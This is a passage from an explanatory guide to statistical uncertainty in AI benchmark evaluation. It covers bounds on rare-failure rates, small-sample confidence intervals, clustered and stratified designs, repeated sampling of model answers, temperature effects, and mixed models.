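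Drug regulators have long faced this problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none had a liver problem, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 liver problems in such a group anyway, so they added a comparison group to see whether the drug made a difference.

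The rule shows that a clean result provides little evidence about very rare behaviour. Showing with 95% confidence that a model causes harm in fewer than one in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, it takes three million. If a model has no failures in 300 test requests and then handles ten million requests a day, the test result is compatible with up to about 100,000 harmful responses daily. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a test of 300 requests will show no failures 74% of the time.

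A single failure doesn't make the calculation useless. One harmful response in 300 raises the upper limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much when testing AI models. If an automated grader recognizes only half of all harmful responses, detecting none in 300 trials gives an upper limit of 2%, not 1%. The limit also doesn't apply to users who are trying to provoke harmful responses, because they come from a different population.

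The rule of three also corrects the misleading interval for the automated system that earns 1 point on most cases and loses 500 on one in 1,000. After 1,000 cases without a loss, the normal interval for its mean utility was 1.00 to 1.00. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the loss rate at 0.3%, so the interval for the mean becomes −0.50 to 1.00, which includes the true value of about 0.5. This calculation requires the analyst to know how large a loss would be.

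### Simulated benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods for language-model benchmarks, many of which have only tens of questions per task. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy. Across five random seeds, these coverage figures varied by only about 0.1 percentage points.

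The 95% normal interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap interval's coverage was also too low. The Wilson interval and the uniform-prior Bayesian interval had coverage close to the stated level even in tiny test sets, and the Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage was above it. The normal and bootstrap intervals were also wider than Wilson or Bayesian intervals with the same actual coverage.

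The rest of the study covered harder problems, for which analysts have fewer ready-made formulas.

To imitate reading tests, where several questions share a passage, the simulation gave each passage its own accuracy, which varied around the model's overall accuracy. In small samples, the ordinary normal interval had too little coverage, and so did a version with a clustered standard error, which allows for related questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the differences between passages had the right coverage at all sample sizes. It draws 10,000 combinations of overall accuracy and scatter between passages from the prior, weights each by how well it predicts the observed scores, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values for overall accuracy.

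For two models tested on different questions, the normal interval for the difference in accuracy was far too narrow in small samples. Replacing 1.96 with a larger value from the t-distribution improved coverage, but with very few questions the intervals became more than 100 percentage points wide. For the odds ratio (one model's odds of a right answer divided by the other's), a standard exact method gave infinitely wide intervals in 43.5% of tests with 3 questions and 1.9% of those with 100. Bayesian intervals with uniform priors had good coverage for both the difference and the odds ratio.

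In simulations of two models answering the same questions, the scores were usually positively correlated, since a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for another. In small samples, the non-Bayesian intervals again contained the true value much less often than their confidence level implies. The researchers recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation.

**F1 scores for classifiers.** A classifier's F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, with recall, the share of positive cases that the model flags, and isn't an average of per-example scores. The Bayesian method puts a uniform prior on the probabilities of the four possible outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives), draws many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution, and computes F1 for each. Its coverage was close to the stated level, while the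 bootstrap's was consistently too low.

### Did the simulations favour the Bayesian methods?

The main simulations drew the true accuracies from a uniform distribution, which is also the prior the Bayesian intervals use. This gave those intervals a large advantage. When the prior matches the true distribution, a 95% credible interval for a single model has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy after every possible test result, so its average coverage has to be 95%. The Wilson interval's good performance is more impressive because it had no such guarantee.

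Bowyer and colleagues recognized the problem and repeated the tests with mismatched priors. They drew the true accuracies from distributions centred on 50%, 83% and 17%, while the Bayesian analysis still assumed a uniform one. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this excess width faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. They also fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95% and generated 3,000 test sets for each, with much the same results.

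This largely resolves the objection for a single model. The wrong prior made the intervals too conservative on average, which is the safer error. Coverage can still be low at particular accuracies, such as the 92.5% in the table for a model with 95% accuracy and 20 questions.

The checks are less reassuring for grouped questions. They changed the distribution of overall accuracy, but still drew the differences between passages from the distribution that the Bayesian model assumed. Passages in a real benchmark may vary differently. For instance, most may be easy and a few nearly impossible. The simulations don't show how well the method would work on such a benchmark.

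The researchers tested two models on the same questions, with the models' accuracies fixed 0, 3 or 8 percentage points apart. The normal interval for paired scores had about the same coverage as the Bayesian interval when the models were equally accurate, but the Bayesian interval was more reliable when their accuracies differed.

Arawjo tested paired methods on a wider range of cases, including very lopsided ones and samples from real benchmark results, and reached a different conclusion. The Bayesian paired method got worse beyond about 125 examples. An adjusted normal interval, developed by Douglas Bonett and Robert Price for paired proportions, had better worst-case coverage and was much faster to compute. Arawjo's cases are the fairer test because they didn't come from the Bayesian method's assumptions, so the Bonett–Price interval looks like the better choice for paired right-or-wrong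 scores.

The case against the normal interval in small samples doesn't depend on any of this, because Brown and colleagues found the same failures by exact calculation at fixed accuracies, without using a prior. Bowyer and colleagues advise against the normal interval for "fewer than a few hundred" examples. They deliberately give no exact cutoff because the number needed depends on the situation.

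### Scores between 0 and 1

The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are for scores of 0 or 1, not for partial credit. A result that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 covers any scores between 0 and 1. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) states the general form. If n independent scores all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their mean is at least t away from true performance is no more than

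2e^(−2nt²)

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for t gives a 95% margin:

t = √(ln 40 / (2n))

With 1,000 examples, Hoeffding's margin is 4.3 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any distribution of scores in that range, with no normal approximation. But the interval is wider than the normal one, which had a margin of 2.1 points for the spam filter. With 20 examples, Hoeffding's margin is 30 points.

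*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains why the interval is so wide. Its width is in effect calculated for a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1, even if the observed scores are nearly identical.

However, some limit on the scores is necessary. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) cites a theorem by Bahadur and Savage that sharply restricts what any method can guarantee in a finite sample without assumptions about the distribution. If scores can be arbitrarily bad, a very bad score could be rare enough to be missing from the test set and still change the mean. Limiting the scores to a very wide range helps little. For utilities between −500 and 1, Hoeffding's margin with 1,000 cases is 21.5 points, which is useless for a system whose mean utility is about 0.5.

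Empirical Bernstein intervals are tighter because they use the observed variance. In the version that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009, the 95% margin is

√(2σ̂² ln 80 / n) + 7 ln 80 / (3(n − 1))

The first term shrinks when the scores are close together. The second allows for the risk that the sample variance is misleadingly small. If half of 1,000 answers again score 0.6 and the other half score 1, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the margin is 2.9 points, compared with 4.3 for Hoeffding and 1.2 for the normal interval. For the spam filter, whose scores are more spread out, the margin is 4.2 points, barely narrower than Hoeffding's.

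Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed another approach in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). To test whether true performance could be m, they imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each score before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the mean were m. If m is correct, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of finishing with $20 or more is at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval therefore consists of every m for which the gambler finishes with less than $20.

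For example, the gambler puts 50 cents on high scores and 50 cents on low ones, and leaves any winnings in each bet. If all 20 answers are right, the bet on low scores loses everything on the first question. The bet on high scores is multiplied by 1/m with each right answer, and ends at 0.5 × (1/m)²⁰ dollars. That reaches $20 when m is 83.2%, which is exactly the Clopper–Pearson limit. Unlike Clopper–Pearson, the betting method also works for partial credit.

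A better betting strategy gives a narrower interval. *STaR-Bets* (2025) argues that earlier strategies pursued the wrong objective for a fixed number of examples, and proposes a new one intended to give narrower intervals in small samples.

If approximate coverage is acceptable, a simpler option is the "logit-t" interval, which Arawjo recommends for partial-credit scores on 15 to 100 examples. It uses the t-distribution on a log-odds scale, so its limits stay between 0 and 1. Arawjo based the choice on simulations that included scores concentrated at 0 or 1. The interval has no guarantee like Hoeffding's, so a betting interval is safer when a test's worst scores are rare and may not have appeared yet.

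## What if the test examples were not drawn independently?

Every interval so far, from the normal to the betting one, assumes that the test examples are drawn independently, but in many test sets they aren't. Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about each passage, multilingual benchmarks repeat one question in several languages, and medical datasets often contain many scans of the same patient. Examples that share a source form a cluster.

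Ten questions about one passage give less information about a model's performance than ten questions about ten different passages. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of the questions wrong, so its results on them are correlated. Similarly, a model that fails a mathematics problem in French will often fail the same problem in German. The usual formula assumes that the questions are independent, which makes the standard error too small in these cases.

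### The clustered standard error

The formula σ²/n leaves out the covariance of each pair of scores, which is the average of (s₁ − μ)(s₂ − μ). This covariance is zero for independent examples and positive when the two scores tend to be high or low together, as they do for questions about the same passage.

If the benchmark's authors chose the passages independently, covariances between questions on different passages are still zero. Those within a passage have to stay in:

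Var(s̄) = σ²/n + (1/n²) Σ Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. Miller estimates it from the observed deviations, which gives the clustered standard error:

SE² = σ̂²/n + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

There is a quicker way to compute almost the same number. Add up the deviations from s̄ within each cluster, call the total D, and take

SE ≈ √(ΣD²) / n

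This works because squaring D produces the products of all pairs of deviations within that cluster. If a model's average is 80%, a passage with all ten answers right has D = 10 × 0.2 = 2. A passage with five right and five wrong has D = 5 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.8 = −3. Large positive or negative values of D mean that the model does well or badly on whole passages.

A common alternative to Miller's formula, the mixed model, assumes that every pair of questions sharing a cluster has the same covariance. Miller's formula doesn't make this assumption. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that the two methods agree on average when the assumption is true. When some passages have much more repetitive questions than others, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the mixed model uses a pooled approximation. In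 an early version of the paper's simulation, the mixed-model software also missed the clustering in weakly clustered right-or-wrong scores, because it estimated zero variance between clusters.

### The design effect

Suppose every cluster has m examples, and every pair within a cluster has correlation ρ, which is their covariance divided by σ². Each of the n examples has m − 1 partners, so the covariances add up to n(m − 1)ρσ², and

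Var(s̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The survey statistician Leslie Kish called the expression in brackets the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies it to model evaluation. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent examples that would be equally informative.

If a test has 500 questions, 10 on each of 50 passages, and scores on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The test is then about as precise as one with 135 independent questions. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.4 percentage points, and the margin of error of a 95% confidence interval rises from 3.5 to 6.7 points.

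Writing more questions about the same passages barely helps:

| Passages | Questions per passage | Total questions | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 135 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | 385 |

If scores on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, a test set with 50 passages can't give more precision than 50/0.3, or about 167, independent questions, however many questions are added per passage. If a test set is limited to 500 questions, they should be spread over as many passages as possible.

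MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) point out in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, that even a tiny correlation within clusters can greatly increase the variance if the clusters are large. With 1,000 examples per cluster and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 11.

### How much it matters on real benchmarks

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM consists of 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns below are calculated from Miller's figures, and the final column shows how often a nominal 95% interval would contain true performance if an analyst ignored the clusters.

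| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Worth in independent questions | Coverage if clusters are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 | 48% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 | 92% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 | 70% |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but a far smaller effective sample size. It has about 16 questions per passage, against three or four for RACE-H, and scores on questions about the same passage are also more strongly correlated. If we assume clusters of equal size, the design effects imply within-cluster correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H.

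Mandujano Reyes found a similar range in simulations with 250 clusters. In three settings with increasingly strong clustering, the clustered standard error averaged 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the ordinary one.

The adjustment sometimes leaves the interval unchanged. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* tested three models on 4,500 decisions about dental X-rays and calculated intervals that allow for several decisions per patient. One model's accuracy was 88.4%, with an interval of 87.5% to 89.3%. The ordinary formula gives the same limits. Evidently, the model's errors on the same patient were only weakly related.

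The effect of dependence on a confidence interval has to be calculated, which requires a record of which examples belong together. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* reports Wilson intervals that treat every image as independent, because the dataset didn't link images to patients. Several images may have come from one patient, which would make the intervals too narrow. Nobody can now calculate by how much, but they could have if the dataset had included a patient number for each image.

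### Choosing the clusters

Clusters are often nested, as when a test set has several scans from each patient and several patients from each hospital. The right level to cluster at depends on how the examples were sampled and what population the score is meant to cover. If a team picked patients at random from one hospital to measure how a model performs there, the patient is the cluster. If the team picked 30 hospitals at random to represent a whole country, the hospital is the cluster, because patients at the same hospital may resemble each other.

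Clusters that are too small leave out real covariances, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix that. Making clusters too large is usually a milder error. The formula then estimates covariances that are really zero, which adds noise and makes intervals longer than necessary. MacKinnon and colleagues discuss two rules of thumb, which are to use the largest feasible clusters or to use the clustering level that gives the largest standard error. They consider the second rule safer because standard errors based on very few large clusters tend to be too small.

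In their own example, they estimated the effect of the minimum wage on teenagers' working hours from 492,827 survey responses. The standard error more than doubled when they clustered by state instead of treating every teenager as independent.

Test examples can also be correlated in two ways at once. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, collected answers to up to 116 survey questions for each of up to 2,700 invented biographies. Answers to the same question resemble each other, and so do answers for the same biography. Two-way clustering adds the variance clustered by question to the variance clustered by biography, then subtracts the part included in both. The study's main conclusions held after this adjustment.

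### When there are few clusters

If every passage has the same number of questions, the clustered formula amounts to treating each passage's mean score as a single data point. For a test with 2,000 questions divided evenly among eight passages, we therefore estimate the standard error from eight means.

The estimate is also too low on average, for the same reason that a variance estimated from single scores is too low when the divisor is n instead of n − 1. With G equal clusters, the estimated variance averages (G − 1)/G of the true value, so with ten clusters it is 10% too low on average. With a single cluster, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

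Multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) removes this bias. The estimate is still noisy, so analysts usually replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier is 2.01 for 50 clusters, 2.26 for 10 and 2.78 for 5.

When clusters differ in size, MacKinnon and colleagues favour the jackknife, which leaves out each cluster in turn and measures how much the result moves. If μ̂₋ is the mean score without one cluster, the variance estimate is

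((G − 1)/G) × Σ(μ̂₋ − s̄)²

For equal clusters, this is the same as the G/(G − 1) correction. Economists are still refining these methods for regressions, where the bias is harder to remove. Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, derive a correction that reduces the relative bias from order 1/G to order 1/G². In their simulations, it performed about as well as the best existing methods, but no method was best in every design.

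Another remedy is to bootstrap whole clusters, as the *evalci* library does. For a test with 50 passages, it draws 50 passages with replacement, keeps all the questions that belong to each, recomputes the mean score, and repeats this thousands of times. Resampling individual questions would break up the clusters and repeat the original error of treating the questions as independent. Resampling passages doesn't solve the problem of having too few of them, because every resample comes from the same few.

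Opinions differ on how many clusters are enough. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) relays a suggestion of 42, or perhaps 20 if the clusters are equal in size, and *GYROval* uses a minimum of about 50. MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed number, because 20 clusters can be fairly reliable in favourable cases and 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones. They describe simulations with 201 clusters, one of which held half the data, where tests that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time did so nearly half the time. The size of the largest cluster is therefore at least as important to report as the number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered intervals were too narrow for small tests, and their Bayesian model is an alternative in such cases.

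### Stratified sampling

Groups can also make a score more precise. If test designers sample from every group in known proportions, the groups are strata, and the choice of groups adds no uncertainty because all of them are included. By contrast, a benchmark with 50 passages includes only some of the passages its designers could have chosen, so the choice of passages adds uncertainty.

The same groups can be clusters or strata, depending on what the score is meant to cover. Mandujano Reyes scored six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects, and treated the subjects as clusters. But the sample included all 14 in proportion to their size, so they are strata if the score is meant to estimate accuracy on MMLU-Pro's own mix of subjects. They would be clusters if the 14 were a random selection from a longer list and the score was meant to cover the whole list.

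Let Wₕ be the share of the population in stratum h, nₕ the number of test examples from it, and s̄ₕ their mean score. The stratified estimate is ΣWₕs̄ₕ. Each s̄ₕ has variance σ̂ₕ²/nₕ, where σ̂ₕ is the standard deviation of scores within that stratum. Multiplying by Wₕ multiplies the variance by Wₕ², and the strata are independent samples, so

Var = Σ Wₕ² σ̂ₕ² / nₕ

Only the spread within each stratum appears here. The ordinary variance also includes the differences between strata:

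σ² = Σ Wₕσₕ² + Σ Wₕ(μₕ − μ)²

Stratifying removes the second term when each stratum's share of the test matches its share of the population. Proportional stratified sampling is therefore at least as precise as simple random sampling of the same size, apart from small rounding effects. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) proves this for the accuracy of a fixed model.

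The spam filter discussed earlier was right on 280 of 400 spam messages and 590 of 600 genuine ones. The variance is 0.21 within the spam stratum and 0.016 within the genuine one. If the developers knew that 40% of all email is spam and chose exactly 400 and 600 for that reason, the standard error is 0.97 percentage points instead of 1.06, about the same improvement as adding 200 emails. Analysts who apply the ordinary formula to a proportionally stratified test set, as Mandujano Reyes did for single models, get intervals that are slightly too wide.

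The gain from stratifying depends on how much the strata differ. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compared random splits of an image dataset with splits that kept the share of each class fixed. For one model, fixing the shares halved the variance of the accuracy and divided the variance of a log-likelihood loss by 48. For three other models, it did not clearly reduce the variance of the accuracy.

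### Unequal sampling and weights

The filter's scores vary much more on spam than on genuine email, so it makes sense to test more spam. For a fixed total, Neyman allocation gives the smallest standard error by making nₕ proportional to Wₕσₕ. For the filter, that means about 705 spam messages and 295 genuine ones, which lowers the standard error to 0.82 points.

The test set no longer resembles the email stream, so the plain average is wrong. With the same accuracy in each stratum, the filter would get about 78% of these 1,000 emails right, but the stratified estimate is still 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 98.3% ≈ 87%. Each example has a weight of Wₕ/nₕ, so one genuine email counts about 3.6 times as much as one spam message. This is the Horvitz–Thompson method, which weights each example by the inverse of its chance of selection.

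Weights help most with rare, large losses. The automated system described earlier loses 500 points on one case in 1,000 and earns 1 point on each of the rest. If the losses happen only under conditions that arise in 1% of cases, and in one in ten of those cases, a random sample of 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.50. Testing 500 cases with those conditions and 500 without, then weighting the two groups by 0.01 and 0.99, reduces it to 0.07. This assumes that losses never happen under other conditions. If the only evidence for that is 500 cases without a loss, the rule of three still allows a loss rate of up to 0.6% under those other conditions, which would lower the mean by about 3 points.

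Neyman allocation also requires an estimate of the spread within each stratum before the test has measured it. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, estimates it from a pilot sample of 5% of each stratum. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimate it with a smaller, cheaper model instead. They have this model answer every question ten times and group the questions by how much its answers differ. They then obtain correct labels for a sample from each group and test the larger model on that sample.

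On a cleaned-up version of the MMLU knowledge benchmark, the variance with proportional allocation averaged 91% of that from random sampling. Approximate Neyman allocation reduced this to 84%, close to the 83% achieved using the true spreads. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 23% fewer labels on average for the same precision, which is worthwhile when experts write the labels. However, reducing the variance to 84% makes an interval only about 8% narrower.

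Poor guesses about the spread can make the estimate less accurate. In experiments on image classifiers and similar models, *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found that Neyman allocation was sometimes less accurate than simple random sampling. Proportional allocation was more dependable but missed the largest gains, so it is the better choice unless we have good evidence about where the scores vary most.

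A test can have clusters inside strata, such as several questions per passage within each of five subjects. The clustered formula then gives the variance of each subject's mean score, which replaces σ̂ₕ²/nₕ in the stratified formula.

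## What if a model's answers vary from run to run?

Unlike the spam filter, a language model usually picks each word of its answer at random, according to probabilities it computes. It may therefore solve a math problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often ask each question several times and average the scores.

Repeated answers to one question form a cluster, so five answers to one question give less information than one answer to each of five questions. But repeated answers let evaluators measure how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and how much from chance in the answers.

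### Question variance and answer variance

Let xᵢ be the model's expected score on question i, the average it would get over unlimited attempts. If the model gets question i right 70% of the time, xᵢ is 0.7. The score on any single attempt is xᵢ plus a chance deviation dᵢ, which averages zero.

Question variance, Q, is the variance of xᵢ from one question to another. Answer variance, A, is the average of dᵢ², the squared deviation when the model answers the same question again. The total variance of a score is the average of

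(xᵢ − μ)² + dᵢ² + 2(xᵢ − μ)dᵢ

The last term averages zero because dᵢ averages zero on every question, easy or hard. That leaves the law of total variance:

σ² = Q + A

For right-or-wrong scores, the answer variance on question i is xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), and the total variance is μ(1 − μ), as before. So at a given accuracy, a test with more answer variance must have less question variance. NIST's summary of AI 800-3 gives an example. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", so the total variance was near 0.14 for both. But the models answered each penguin question more consistently, and their performance varied more between penguin questions. Repeating the questions would therefore help more with the precision of the Formal Fallacies score, while a more precise penguin score would mainly require more questions.

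With one answer per question, the ordinary standard error σ̂/√n already includes both kinds of variance. With K answers per question, the score for each question is the average of its K answers. Averaging divides the answer variance by K and leaves the question variance alone:

standard error = √((Q + A/K) / n)

### How many answers per question?

Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The average of x is then 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3. The question variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the answer variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, K answers multiply the variance of the mean score by (1 + 2/K)/3:

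| Answers per question | Variance of the mean score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 6 | 44% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 58% |

A second answer to each question removes as much variance as all later answers combined. Miller's rule is to stop adding answers once A/K is much smaller than Q, because nearly all the remaining variance then comes from the questions.

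Repetition can help less on real benchmarks than in this example. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. Unlimited repetition could narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that would benefit most. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems, which left little run-to-run variation to average out. These figures come from one benchmark at a fairly low level of randomness, so they may not apply to a test with more problems of middling difficulty.

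If new questions cost nothing, evaluators get the most precision from a given number of answers by asking each question once, since every new question averages out both kinds of variance. But good questions can cost far more than answers. If writing and checking a question costs c times as much as one answer, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of answers per question is

K = √(c × A/Q)

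On their benchmark, repetition is worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five answers per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much. The exact number of answers matters little. If problems cost ten times more than that, staying with five answers would make the interval only 1.3% wider than it would be under the best design.

Evaluators can remove answer variance entirely on a multiple-choice test if the model answers without writing out its reasoning first. They use the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the score. According to Miller, this achieves the same result as repeating the question an unlimited number of times. It doesn't work when the model has to reason in text before answering, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

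### Why not turn the temperature down?

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature 0, the model is supposed to pick the most probable word every time, so lowering the temperature looks like an easy way to get rid of answer variance.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this variance unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower temperature. Suppose that on a true/false test at temperature 1, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The answer variance disappears, but the question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, so the standard error doesn't change.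 Averaging several answers per question would reduce the standard error at temperature 1, but not at temperature 0.

Lowering the temperature can change the expected score. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, its expected accuracy is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. The 75% figure may be correct for temperature 0, but it is a biased estimate of accuracy at temperature 1.

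Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same trade-off between answer variance and question variance in real results from CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. Most of the noise in score differences between pairs of models was answer variance at temperature 0.8 and question variance at 0.2. The total noise was similar at both temperatures.

In practice, answers can vary from run to run even at temperature 0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested AI agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Each agent was a language model combined with software that gives it tools and manages its work. In ten runs at temperature 0, one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Small rounding differences and the way servers batch requests can change one word of the model's output. If that changes the agent's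 first step, the agent may end up with a different solution.

Temperature also had a large effect on one agent's average score, which was 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another agent scored about the same at both temperatures the researchers tried. This seems a decisive argument against changing the temperature to reduce variation between runs, because nobody can know in advance whether the change will affect an agent's average score.

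Some newer models don't let users choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature settings. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message showing that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1.

### These questions, or questions like them?

A single test can have two valid standard errors, one for each of the two kinds of accuracy in AI 800-3. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's summary, uses "benchmark accuracy" for the model's expected score on the exact questions in the test, which is the average of x₁ to xₙ. Generalized accuracy is the model's expected score over all similar questions, which is μ.

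The average score is the natural estimate of both. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so only the answers vary:

standard error for benchmark accuracy = √(A / (nK))

For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions adds its own variance:

standard error for generalized accuracy = √((Q + A/K) / n)

Suppose a model answers 200 questions five times each and gets about 76.5% of the 1,000 answers right, with a question variance of 0.10 and an answer variance of 0.08. For benchmark accuracy, the standard error is √(0.08/1,000), or 0.9 percentage points. For generalized accuracy, it is √((0.10 + 0.016)/200), or 2.4 points.

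An analyst who treats the 1,000 answers as independent gets √(0.18/1,000), or 1.3 points, which is wrong for both:

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.9 points | 74.7% to 78.2% |
| Generalized accuracy | 2.4 points | 71.7% to 81.2% |
| 1,000 "independent" answers | 1.3 points | 73.8% to 79.1% |

The last interval would contain the generalized accuracy only about 73% of the time, and the benchmark accuracy 99.7% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about the same size in their programming results. For the median model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

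The figure of 1.3 points would be right if the test had 1,000 questions with one answer to each. Unlimited answers to the same 200 questions would reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy only from 2.4 points to 2.2.

Analysts can get an interval for generalized accuracy by applying the ordinary formula to the 200 question averages, without separating the two variances. An interval for benchmark accuracy requires an estimate of the answer variance, and therefore at least two answers to each question, because a single correct answer doesn't show whether the model gets that question right always or only sometimes.

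### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues compared ways of computing these intervals on simulated data and on results from 22 language models. The models' results came from three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of knowledge.

NIST's summary plots accuracy estimates and confidence intervals for some of the models on GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave similar accuracies but intervals of different widths. The ordinary interval was the widest for both benchmark and generalized accuracy, though it suits only generalized accuracy. Leaving out question variance made the interval for benchmark accuracy much narrower. For generalized accuracy, running more trials per question narrowed the interval, and using a generalized linear mixed model narrowed it further. Some pairs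 of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A mixed model describes the probability p of a right answer with an equation. In a simple version, each language model has an ability a, each question has an easiness b, and

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever a and b are. The abilities are "fixed effects", one unknown number for each language model. The easiness values are "random effects", which the analyst treats as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. "Mixed" refers to this combination. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used a similar equation to compare language models on yes/no questions about 200 research papers, with a random effect for each paper.

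A model with ability 1.5 has an 82% chance of answering correctly on a question with b = 0, 92% with b = 1 and 38% with b = −2. Its generalized accuracy is the average of these chances over the distribution of b. If b has a standard deviation of 2, that average is about 71.5%, well below the 82% for a typical question, because very hard questions lower the average more than very easy ones raise it.

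The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. The ordinary interval works whatever the pattern of question difficulty. The simple mixed model assumes that easiness follows a bell curve, so it needs to estimate only one number for the spread, and it uses the answers of all the tested models to do so. It also assumes that a question that is hard for one model is equally hard, on the log-odds scale, for the others. The narrower interval is a real gain if these assumptions are roughly true, but otherwise it may be too narrow. NIST claims greater precision only for mixed models that are "well specified".

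At least some of the assumptions can be tested. In *HiBayES*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute to Bayesian models of this kind, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe a case where one fails. They ran several language models about ten times per task on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, a model succeeded every time or failed every time. A standard statistical model that assumes tasks of the same type share a success rate would predict a mix of successes and failures on many more tasks.

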